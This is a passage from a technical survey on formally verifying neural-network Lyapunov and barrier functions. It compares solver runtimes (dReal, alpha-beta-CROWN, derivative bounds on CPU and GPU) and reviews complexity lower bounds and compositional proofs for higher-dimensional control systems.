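| no | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | 15.8 ms | timeout |
| yes | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | 1.3 ms | – |
| yes | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | 0.7 ms | – |

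dReal took 383 and 312 times as long on the two problems it solved. There are no dReal times for the systems with control inputs. The run with three million regions is presumably the cart-pole. The counts include regions that the verifier later cut, so only about half of them are final pieces. The mesh became finest where B or the left-hand side of the condition is close to zero, in line with the earlier estimate that small margins need small boxes.

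These figures also separate the two factors in a proof's running time, which are the time per region and the number of regions. The largest network has about 15 times as many weights as the smaller ones, and each region took about 13 times as long. The cart-pole run was slow because it had millions of regions, even though each took less than a millisecond.

### Better bounds or faster hardware

Both of these comparisons pair better bounds with a GPU, so neither shows how much each contributes. Wei and colleagues ran their own solver, with its bounds based on derivatives, on both kinds of processor, an Intel Core i9-13900K and an Nvidia RTX 4090. They trained each network from four random seeds. The table gives the mean time to prove that V decreases, where V has one hidden layer of 128 tanh neurons:

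| System | States | dReal, CPU | Derivative bounds, CPU | Derivative bounds, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 989 s | 0.79 s | 0.71 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | 3.80 s | 1.53 s | 1.92 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s | 1.65 s | 1.29 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | over 4 h | 88.5 s | 13.3 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 h | 1.92 h | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | over 12 h | 9.53 h |

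Two of dReal's mean running times understate how long it took. dReal timed out after an hour on two of the four runs for the pendulum and three of the four for the third-order system. Counting each timeout as one hour would raise the means to about 2,300 and 2,700 seconds.

On the cartpole, changing the solver but staying on the CPU made the proof at least 160 times faster, and moving the new solver to the GPU made it another 7 times faster. The GPU speedup rose to 16 times when V had two hidden layers and 22 times when it had three, and it was 14 times on the quadrotor. On the two-state systems, the GPU either hardly helped or slowed the proof down.

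Wei and colleagues also tried the GPU with their zeroth-order bounds, which use only a Lipschitz constant. Together with the other runs, this gives four combinations for the cartpole:

| Bounds and hardware | V > 0 | V decreases |
|---|---|---|
| dReal's intervals, CPU | over 1 h | over 4 h |
| Lipschitz constant only, GPU | over 4 h | over 4 h |
| Derivative bounds, CPU | 0.57 s | 88.5 s |
| Derivative bounds, GPU | 0.35 s | 13.3 s |

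Better bounds made the problem solvable on both the CPU and the GPU, and running on the GPU did not compensate for weaker bounds. The CPU comparison still somewhat favours the new solver because it can process boxes in batches and may use several of the processor's 24 cores, while dReal's loop handles one box at a time.

With two states, the weaker bounds were faster. The Lipschitz version proved the pendulum's decrease condition in 0.17 seconds, versus 0.71 for the full solver, because the extra boxes add little time in two dimensions and each box takes less work. dReal's bounds have the same convergence order as the Lipschitz bounds, but dReal timed out on half of these runs, so the order alone does not explain its running times. Interval bounds also have a larger error constant, which grows as layers compose, whereas training keeps the Lipschitz constant of V fixed at any depth.

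The times for V > 0 on the pendulum show the effect of depth most clearly:

| Hidden layers | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN | Derivative bounds, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 0.93 s | 0.03 s |
| 2 | 55 s | 1.27 s | 0.04 s |
| 3 | over 1 h | 1.67 s | 0.05 s |

With one hidden layer, dReal was faster than alpha-beta-CROWN. Adding a second layer multiplied dReal's time by about 900 and the number of weights by about 44. If the work per box rose in proportion to the weights, the number of boxes rose about 20-fold, which with two inputs corresponds to bounds four to five times looser. On the decrease condition for the unicycle and the third-order system, dReal ran out of memory once V had two hidden layers.

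Wei and colleagues also ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the decrease condition, but got times only for the pendulum, which took 4.39 to 8.75 seconds. On the other systems, its bounds contained undefined values or the program stopped with an internal error. We therefore can't use this experiment to rank bound propagation against derivative bounds on the harder condition. For V > 0, alpha-beta-CROWN worked on every system, taking 14 seconds with six states and 11 seconds with eight.

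### Intervals on a graphics processor

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, by Tsao and Talbot, describes JET, a solver that runs interval branch-and-prune on a GPU. JET rounds every interval outwards, contracts intervals forwards and backwards through the network, and splits only on the inputs. It also tests the midpoint of each box for a counterexample.

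JET was tested on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark designed to check whether verifiers give correct answers. Each network has a single hidden layer of ReLUs. With five minutes per problem, JET solved two of the three small problems and timed out on the other seven problems. Both solved problems had counterexamples, so JET completed no proofs. It solved the same two on the CPU.

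Tsao and Talbot suggest two reasons for the timeouts. First, JET breaks every formula into constraints on at most three variables, so a weighted sum of 100 terms becomes about 200 constraints, which increases the work per box. Second, the interval bounds may be too loose, which would increase the number of boxes. The experiment does not show which matters more, but Tsao and Talbot plan to address both, so future versions may.

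These results do not carry over directly to dReal on a smooth network. SAT-ReLU may be an unusually bad case for splitting inputs, and a better encoding might help JET a lot. IBEX, an established interval solver, crashed on the same problems, so there is no running time for it to compare. Still, the outcome agrees with the cartpole experiment, where the GPU also did not make up for weak bounds.

Two faster tools gave wrong answers in the same tests. Verifiers usually begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample, but Tsao and Talbot switched these attacks off. In three runs on the small problems, alpha-beta-CROWN then reported that a network was safe although other tools had found a counterexample. PyRAT made the same mistake twice on the GPU, where it does not control rounding. Its CPU version, which uses sound rounding, made no mistakes but decided only one of the nine problems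 within the time limit.

In the 2025 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN had answered the whole benchmark correctly, with attacks enabled and a mixed-integer linear programming solver. Tsao and Talbot interpret the wrong answers as rounding errors but did not trace them to a particular step, so a fault in an unusual configuration remains possible. Either way, dReal's times include outward rounding, unlike some of the faster times.

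### Differences between the set-ups

The experiments differ in several other ways that affect the times:

| Experiment | Hardware | Source of the networks | Left out near the equilibrium | Solver precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | not reported | their own training method | the set V ≤ c1 | not reported for dReal |
| Barrier functions | Intel i7-6700K, Nvidia GTX 1060 | the same study | nothing | not reported for dReal |
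| Wei and colleagues | Intel i9-13900K, Nvidia RTX 4090 | their own training method | a ball, or a cube for alpha-beta-CROWN | 10⁻⁶ |
| Tsao and Talbot | two Intel Xeon E5-2680 v4, Nvidia V100 | competition benchmark | not applicable | 10⁻⁶ for JET |

The GTX 1060 is an old mid-range card, so the speedups of over 300 times on barrier functions did not need expensive hardware. These speedups come from both the bounds and the GPU.

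A different precision setting should matter little when dReal finishes a proof, because it then discards every box before the threshold applies. The setting matters more for the timeouts. At 10⁻⁶, dReal keeps splitting boxes that it would stop splitting at its default of 0.001, so some of the timeouts might have been quick but inconclusive answers with the default setting. Wei and colleagues' own solver may also accept a violation of up to 10⁻⁶.

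The region left out around the equilibrium has a larger effect. In their two-state systems, Li and colleagues leave out at most 0.08% of the region of attraction, the states from which the system returns to the equilibrium. Wei and colleagues leave out a ball, but alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only linear constraints, so they gave it a cube that contains the ball. With eight states, the cube has 63 times the volume of the ball, which makes the problem easier for alpha-beta-CROWN.

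They measured how much the shape can affect the running time of a related check, which confirms that the excluded ball lies inside a region that trajectories cannot leave. For the robot arm, their solver took 7.67 seconds with the ball and 0.34 seconds with the largest cube that fits inside it. Changing only the shape made the check about 23 times faster.

In all three comparisons with dReal, the people who proposed the faster method also trained the networks. Wei and colleagues limit the Lipschitz constant of V during training, and their derivative bounds depend on that limit. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced their method's running time on the quadrotor from 506 to 293 seconds. dReal ran on networks with the same limit, but its interval bounds don't use it directly. dReal might do better on networks trained to give tight interval bounds, but none of the groups tried any.

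The size of the domain could explain most of the difference between two cartpole verification times. Li and colleagues verified their cartpole with alpha-beta-CROWN in 76,443 seconds, or 21 hours, while Wei and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for theirs. The first domain has about 5,400 times the volume of the second, and the first proof took about 5,700 times as long. These ratios are close partly by accident, because the networks, verifiers and physical constants also differ. But the box-count formula predicts that the number of boxes grows in proportion to the volume.

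### Growth with the number of states

Li and colleagues got no answer from dReal on the four-state cartpole. They trained controllers for three six-state systems but formally verified a property of only one, a planar quadrotor. The proof covers only the band where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. It shows that trajectories starting with V ≤ 0.2 never leave that set, but not that they converge. The verification took 209,504 seconds, or about 58 hours.

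The other claims about the six-state systems rely on gradient searches that found no counterexample. With twelve states, the searches still found counterexamples, so the only support is a simulation of over a million trajectories, all of which converged.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, proved the whole decrease condition for their planar quadrotor in 506 seconds. Li and colleagues' domain is on average about 38 times as wide on each side as Wei and colleagues', so its volume is about 3 billion times as large. The number of states alone does not determine whether a proof is feasible.

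If every state had the same range, error constant and margin, the box-count formula would multiply the number of boxes by a fixed factor for each added state. The measured factors are:

| Bounds and measurement | States | Factor per added state |
|---|---|---|
| dReal, time for V > 0 | 2 to 3 | 330–550 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, time for the decrease of V | 2 to 4 | about 145 |
| Linear bounds on simplices, number of regions | 2 to 4 | 26 |
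| Derivative bounds on the CPU, time for V > 0 | 4 to 6 | 3.5 |
| Derivative bounds on the CPU, time for V > 0 | 6 to 8 | 4.7 |
| Derivative bounds on the GPU, time for the decrease of V | 4 to 6 | 6.2 |
| Derivative bounds on the GPU, time for the decrease of V | 6 to 8 | 8.2 |

The first factor is uncertain because dReal's time on the three-state system varied widely between seeds, with a mean of 33 seconds and a standard deviation of 27. The second is probably too low because start-up time inflates the two-state runs. The third does not depend on the hardware, but it assumes that the largest count is for the cart-pole. The earlier example with a margin of 0.1 had factors of 200 at convergence order 1 and 20 at order 2. The factors for dReal and the simplices are in the same range, but the constants in that example were only illustrative.

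The derivative bounds are the best test of how running time grows with the number of states, because they have results for four, six and eight states. A power law would have an exponent of about 9 from four to six states and 15 from six to eight. The times fit an exponential better, growing by a factor of 6 to 8 with each added state.

However, this fit depends partly on the choice of domains. Their volumes are 8.9 for the cartpole, 1.5 for the quadrotor and 15.3 for the robot arm. Dividing each time by the volume changes the two factors for the decrease condition from 6.2 and 8.2 to about 15 and 2.5. The times still grow steeply, but no longer follow a single exponential. Each step also changes the system, its margins and the network. For the robot arm, Wei and colleagues also used interval bounds on the derivatives to save time.

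The Hyperlyve tests on cubic systems give a steadier comparison because the systems are similar. Alpha-beta-CROWN's time grew by a factor of 1.6 per state from two to six states and 2.2 per state from six to ten. The ReLU networks in these tests had only two neurons per state, so the low factors are weak evidence of how time would grow for larger tanh networks.

The factor from a similar problem is more useful for planning a proof than an average over all these experiments. If the simplex method's factor stayed at 26, a six-state system would need about 2 billion regions, which would take 16 days on the GTX 1060. If the derivative bounds' factor stayed at 8.2, a ten-state system would take about a month on the RTX 4090, and a twelve-state system would take about five years.

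## The part of the cost that no algorithm avoids

Each running time reported so far depends on the method used. On the four-state cartpole, a solver with derivative bounds finished in 88 seconds, while dReal had not finished after four hours on the same processor, so nearly all of dReal's time came from its bounds rather than from the problem itself. Lower bounds on running time limit how much a future solver could still save. They are theorems that every correct algorithm must spend at least a certain time on some instances. Most of them rest on unproved assumptions that nearly all researchers believe, such as P ≠ NP.

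### Why ReLU verification is NP-hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Their proof turns any 3-SAT formula into a network, as Ferlez and Shoukry recount in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020). A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. A fast verifier would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT and thousands of other problems with no known fast algorithm.

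Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an encoding that is easy to check by hand. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and "not x" has the value 1 − x. Every clause gets four ReLU neurons:

- Three neurons, one for each part of the clause, compute ReLU(value − 1/2) and have output weight 2/3.
- The fourth computes ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3) and has output weight −1.

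If t parts of the clause are true, the first three neurons together add t/3 and the fourth subtracts (t − 1)/3, or nothing when t is 0. A clause therefore adds 1/3 to the output if it is satisfied and 0 if it is violated. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a larger output than their rounded versions. With 90 clauses, the largest output is 30 if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most 29.67 otherwise. A verifier that can decide whether the output stays below 30 can therefore also decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

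Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. A counterexample is a single point that anyone can check, but no one knows how to give a short proof for every true claim, so a proof may have to list a huge number of boxes. Wayment and colleagues proved that checking Lyapunov functions built from ReLU networks is also coNP-complete.

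This encoding gives every logical variable its own input. A network with six inputs can therefore encode only formulas with at most six variables, and a computer can quickly check their 64 or fewer assignments. NP-hardness thus leaves open whether verification is easy for networks with few inputs and many neurons, which is the usual case for dReal.

### Few inputs and many neurons

The box-count formula used n for the number of inputs, but the complexity literature uses it for the number of neurons in a hidden layer. From here on, d is the number of inputs and l is the number of layers, including the output layer.

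Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that cuts the input space along the neurons' hyperplanes, as Wayment and colleagues do for one hidden layer, and then continues with each later layer. The first hidden layer gives at most about n^d regions. The network so far is linear on each region, so the neurons of the second hidden layer also have flat boundaries there and cut the region into at most about n^d pieces. After all l − 1 hidden layers, there are at most about n^((l−1)d) pieces, and one linear program for each piece and each output constraint settles the claim. With 50 neurons in every hidden layer, the largest possible numbers of pieces are:

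| Inputs | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 | 1.6 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4 | 251,176 | 63 billion | 1.6 × 10^16 |
| 6 | 18 million | 3.3 × 10^14 | 6.1 × 10^21 |

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the time is polynomial in the number of neurons. Ferlez and Shoukry proved this earlier for networks with one hidden layer. With n neurons and d inputs, their worst-case time grows like n^(d+2) times the time to solve a linear program, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies n^(d+2) by 16 with two inputs and by 256 with six. They also proved a polynomial bound for two-level lattice networks, which compute the maximum of several minima of linear functions. Such a network can represent any continuous piecewise linear function, but converting a deep network to this form may make it exponentially larger, so the bound does not make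 deep networks easy to verify.

The remaining hope is to get d out of the exponent of n. For a network with d inputs and n neurons, algorithms that take 2^d · n² steps and n^d steps are both polynomial for fixed d, but with six inputs and 1,000 neurons the first takes 64 million steps and the second takes 10^18. Parameterised complexity is the study of which problems have algorithms of the first kind, where the parameter may multiply the running time by any amount but doesn't affect the exponent of the problem size. Some problems about networks have such algorithms. Froese and colleagues cite one for deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output, and its running time depends on d only through the factor (d + 1)^d.

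For verification, they prove that no such algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If it holds, the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to d for every fixed depth of one or more hidden layers. Formally, the result rules out any running time of the form f(d) · N^(o(d)), where N is the number of bits needed to write the network down and o(d) stands for anything that grows more slowly than d. Enumerating the regions is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case, apart from constant factors in the exponent.

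### Finding a clique with a verifier

The proof starts from a graph whose nodes are divided into k groups. The task is to pick one node from each group so that the chosen nodes form a clique, meaning that every two of them share an edge. The number of steps needed to try all combinations has k in the exponent, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

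Froese and colleagues build a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, one for each group:

1. Give every node an integer label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. For three groups of two nodes, the labels {1, 2}, {4, 8} and {13, 21} work.
2. For each group, add a function of that group's input that is 0 almost everywhere and has a narrow spike of height 1 at each label.
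3. For each pair of groups, add a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike of height 1 at the sum for each edge. If the nodes labelled 2 and 8 share an edge, there is a spike at 10.
4. Add all these functions together.

Each spike takes three ReLU neurons. With three groups there are three functions for the groups and three for the pairs, so the output reaches 6 exactly when the inputs are the labels of a clique. If the graph has no clique, then at every point at least one function is 0, and the output never exceeds 5. Deciding whether the output stays below 5.5 therefore decides whether the graph has a clique. Because k groups need only k inputs, a verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than the number of inputs would find cliques faster than the hypothesis allows.

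### Deep networks with one or two inputs

Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with one input when the depth may grow, and that the exponent then grows at least in proportion to the number of layers. The single input encodes many choices as the digits of one large number. For example, six choices among 100 options fit into an integer below 10^12 as base-100 digits. Each of the first six hidden layers extracts one digit with steep step functions, and later layers check the choices. A solver that splits the range of this input might need a trillion pieces.

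Bournez and colleagues prove that verification stays NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer. Their construction simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by running one network repeatedly on its own output. A controller works similarly, since each action changes the state it sees next. Whether a state ever reaches a given set is undecidable when the number of such steps is unlimited.

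A Lyapunov function replaces a statement about whole trajectories with an inequality at each state, which a solver can try to verify on a bounded box. But someone has to find a suitable function first, and a failed search does not prove that the system is unstable.

### Random noise on the weights

The hard networks above have carefully chosen weights, so they might be isolated cases that a little noise would make easy. Some famous worst cases are like this. The simplex method for linear programs, for instance, can take exponential time, but its expected time becomes polynomial after small random changes to the numbers in the problem.

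Soltanalian proves that adding small random noise to ReLU networks does not give any exact verifier polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Most researchers think that is false. The proof uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, on every weight and bias, and the original weights lie between −1 and 1.

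The proof relies on a gap version of 3-SAT, in which it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. With 600 clauses, the encoding's largest output is 200 in the first case and at most 180 in the second, so a threshold of 190 leaves a margin of at least 10 on each side. The expected total effect of the noise on the output is at most about 5.4. The margin and this bound both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise almost never changes the answer, and the noisy network is as hard to verify as the original.

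This theorem still concerns the worst-case original network, and the number of inputs grows with the size of the formula. The theorem does not settle whether noise helps with six inputs, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard.

### From exact ReLU questions to dReal's questions

dReal receives smooth networks and answers up to a tolerance, while most of these theorems are about exact answers for ReLU networks. With tanh, the exact problem may not even have an algorithm. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, study networks that may combine ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and the function ln(1 + ReLU(x)). They prove that exact verification of these networks is decidable if and only if Tarski's exponential function problem is. That problem asks for an algorithm that decides every statement about the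 real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. It dates from the 1950s, and Bollig still listed it as open in April 2026.

A tolerance removes this obstacle but not the exponential worst case. Isac and colleagues report an earlier result that approximate verification is NP-complete for ReLU, the sigmoid and other activation functions with bounded slope. Bournez and colleagues prove the same for tanh, the sigmoid and most other common activation functions with only six neurons per layer. Here the verifier must return yes if some output comes within δ of the target set and no if every output stays more than 2δ away, and may return either in between. The network has four inputs, two of them fixed at zero, and its depth grows with the size of the encoded problem.

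The clique argument also carries over to tanh. Two steep tanh neurons can replace the three ReLU neurons of each spike at a label a:

```
½ × tanh(160 × (x - a + 1/16))  -  ½ × tanh(160 × (x - a - 1/16))
```

This function is within 10^−8 of 1 at the label and within 10^−8 of 0 at distances of 1/8 or more. Wider copies of it replace the spikes for the edges. Even with a million spikes, the errors add up to less than 0.01, so the outputs with and without a clique still differ by almost 1. So under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a verifier for tanh networks with one hidden layer also needs a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to d, even with a tolerance of, say, 0.2.

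Many practical problems avoid this worst case because the networks that produce it are extremely steep relative to their domains. The labels in the clique network can be as large as the cube of the number of nodes, and the output has to rise and fall within 1/8 of each label. In Bournez and colleagues' construction, every simulated shift of the machine's tape multiplies a coordinate by four, so small differences grow exponentially with depth. A controller trained to respond smoothly is unlikely to be this steep.

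A limit on steepness helps a great deal. If F changes by at most L times the largest change in any input, the zeroth-order bounds described earlier have an error constant C of L/2. On a domain of width D with margin m, the number of boxes is then about

```
( L × D / (2m) )^d
```

and each one takes a single evaluation of the network. With L = 1, D = 2 and m = 0.1, six inputs require a million evaluations, whether the network has a hundred neurons or a hundred thousand. The number of inputs is still in the exponent, but the number of neurons no longer appears in the base.

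The difficulty is finding L. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and that with two hidden layers, even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. It is easier to build the limit into the network during training, as Wei and colleagues do for V. But the decrease condition also contains V's gradient and the system's equations, which need their own limits.

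High accuracy also unavoidably increases running time, at least for a related problem. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) reports a result by Cao and colleagues on estimating the Lipschitz constant of a convex network with one hidden layer to within a fraction ε. Cao and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows like 1/ε to the power (d − 1)/2. They also prove that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can have an exponent of 1/ε that grows more slowly than d. The box-count formula has a similar exponent, d/2, for bounds of convergence order 2.

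### What function values alone can prove

One classical lower bound holds without unproved assumptions, but only for algorithms that treat F as a black box. Such an algorithm is given L and can evaluate F at any point, but has no access to its formula.

As in the earlier argument for a constant function, if every evaluation returns m and the algorithm skips one box of width 2m/L, F could dip to 0 inside that box without its slope exceeding L. The algorithm therefore needs as many evaluations as the zeroth-order bounds do. With L = 10, D = 2 and m = 0.1, that is 100^d evaluations, or a trillion for six inputs.

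A limit H on the second derivatives forces the function to bend gradually, so a hidden dip of depth m needs a radius of at least 2·√(m/H). For H = 10 and the same D and m, the boxes are 0.4 wide and the lower bound falls to 5^d, or 15,625 evaluations for six inputs. Evaluating gradients as well does not help, since the gradient is zero everywhere outside the dip. The bound is proportional to 1/m^(d/2), so methods of convergence order 2 have the best possible exponent among those that use only values, gradients and a limit on curvature.

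dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN can do better because they read the formula. Linear bounds, for example, settled the average of six copies of the two-neuron network in one box, although that problem has 12 inputs and a black-box method would have had to rule out a dip in every part of a 12-dimensional domain. The black-box bound does apply to testing. If a team samples the states of a controller and knows only a slope limit, it needs this many samples before they amount to a proof.

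### Proving a networked system part by part

A problem with many inputs may consist of small problems that barely affect each other. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis*, used this structure to verify a system with 20 states in dReal. The system consists of ten two-state Van der Pol oscillators, each weakly coupled to a few others.

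They trained a separate tanh network V_i for every oscillator as if the others did not exist. The proof then has to show that V_i still decreases when the other oscillators push on oscillator i, and Liu and colleagues split this into two kinds of inequality:

1. For each neighbour j, find a number g_ij that the effect of j on the rate of change of V_i never exceeds. This check involves the states of two oscillators, so at most four inputs.
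2. Prove that V_i's own rate of change plus the sum of these numbers is negative. This check involves only the two states of oscillator i.

At 200 boxes per side, as in the earlier box-count example, a joint proof over 20 states would need about 10^46 boxes, compared with 1.6 billion for a four-state check. Close to the equilibrium, where the margin vanishes, one approach uses quadratic functions and a test based on the linearised system, then extends the region outwards in steps.

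The numbers g_ij are based on the worst case, in which every neighbour pushes with maximum strength in the least favourable direction, and this makes the region smaller. The scale in the table is the factor by which Liu and colleagues had to shrink the thresholds verified for the separate oscillators before the proof for the whole system succeeded. At a higher density, each oscillator may have more neighbours.

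| Density | Hidden layers | Scale | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 × 20 | 0.27 | 18,304 s |
| 3 | 2 × 30 | 0.33 | 38,521 s |
| 3 | 3 × 10 | 0.29 | 46,611 s |
| 4 | 2 × 20 | failed | 2,952 s |
| 4 | 2 × 30 | 0.23 | 35,831 s |
| 4 | 3 × 10 | 0.21 | 35,736 s |

Polynomial Lyapunov functions, the usual alternative to networks, reached scales of only 0.15 and 0.09. Even a scale of 0.33 would leave only about 1/65,000 of the 20-dimensional volume if the V_i were quadratic, although it would leave a third of each oscillator's area. The coupling also has to be weak. Its strength was at most 0.1 here, and a few extra connections made one of the three network shapes fail.

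Depth slowed dReal even on the separate oscillators. dReal took about 200 seconds on a network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons and about 2,000 seconds on one with three layers of 10, even though the second network had less than a quarter as many weights.

Working part by part also allows a certified region whose shape fills more of the domain. A single quadratic Lyapunov function certifies an ellipsoid, which fills very little of a high-dimensional box. On a ring of coupled states, Wei and colleagues found that the region certified for a standard linear controller covered 60% of the domain with two states, 22% with four, 4.3% with six and 0.55% with eight. Much of this drop is due to geometry, because the largest ball inside a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions and 1.6% in eight. Separate functions for each part certify a product of regions, which can fill far more of the box. The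 product of ten discs, each the largest that fits in its square, fills 9% of the 20-dimensional cube, whereas the largest ball fills about 0.000002%.

Reusing parts of an old proof can save time when a system grows. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) cut the verification time for a vehicle platoon from 236 to 61 seconds by keeping the existing controllers and training only locally.

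### Other structure and its price

Some functions have many inputs but vary in only a few directions. If the first layer of a six-input network combines its inputs into just two different sums, the rest of the network depends only on those sums, and the solver can split their ranges instead of the six inputs. In the box-count example, that reduces 64 trillion boxes to 40,000. Trained weights rarely have this form exactly, so the user has to bound the effect of the ignored directions and subtract it from the margin. If the ignored directions can change F by 0.02 and the margin is 0.1, a margin of 0.08 remains for the proof. This shortcut doesn't work for a Lyapunov function V itself, because a V that ignored some direction would stay at zero along it and violate V > 0. It may still work for a barrier function or for the controller inside the decrease condition.

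Convex networks are also easier to bound. Das and colleagues note that a ReLU network is input-convex if every weight after the first layer is nonnegative, and that such a network can be minimised in polynomial time. Its maximum over a box is always at a corner, so 64 evaluations are enough to find it for six inputs. Tanh is not convex, but softplus, ln(1 + e^x), can replace ReLU with a smooth function and keep the network convex. However, a convex V can only certify convex regions, and the decrease condition, which is the harder half of a Lyapunov proof, is generally not convex, so these methods don't generally apply to it.

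Larger margins reduce the number of boxes as the box-count formula predicts, as long as the function does not also become steeper. The timing experiments changed networks, systems and domains together, so they do not isolate this effect. The trade-off depends on the claim. For a Lyapunov function, a larger margin may require a more forceful controller or a larger excluded region around the equilibrium. With many inputs, a large margin does not remove the difficulty in general, because Soltanalian's hard networks have margins that grow with network size.

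Shrinking the domain is the most predictable way to reduce the computation. The number of boxes falls in proportion to the domain's volume, consistent with the two cartpole proofs compared earlier, so with twelve inputs, halving every side divides the number by 4,096. The smaller proof covers fewer starting states, and it is useful only if trajectories that start inside the verified region stay there, which the user must also prove.
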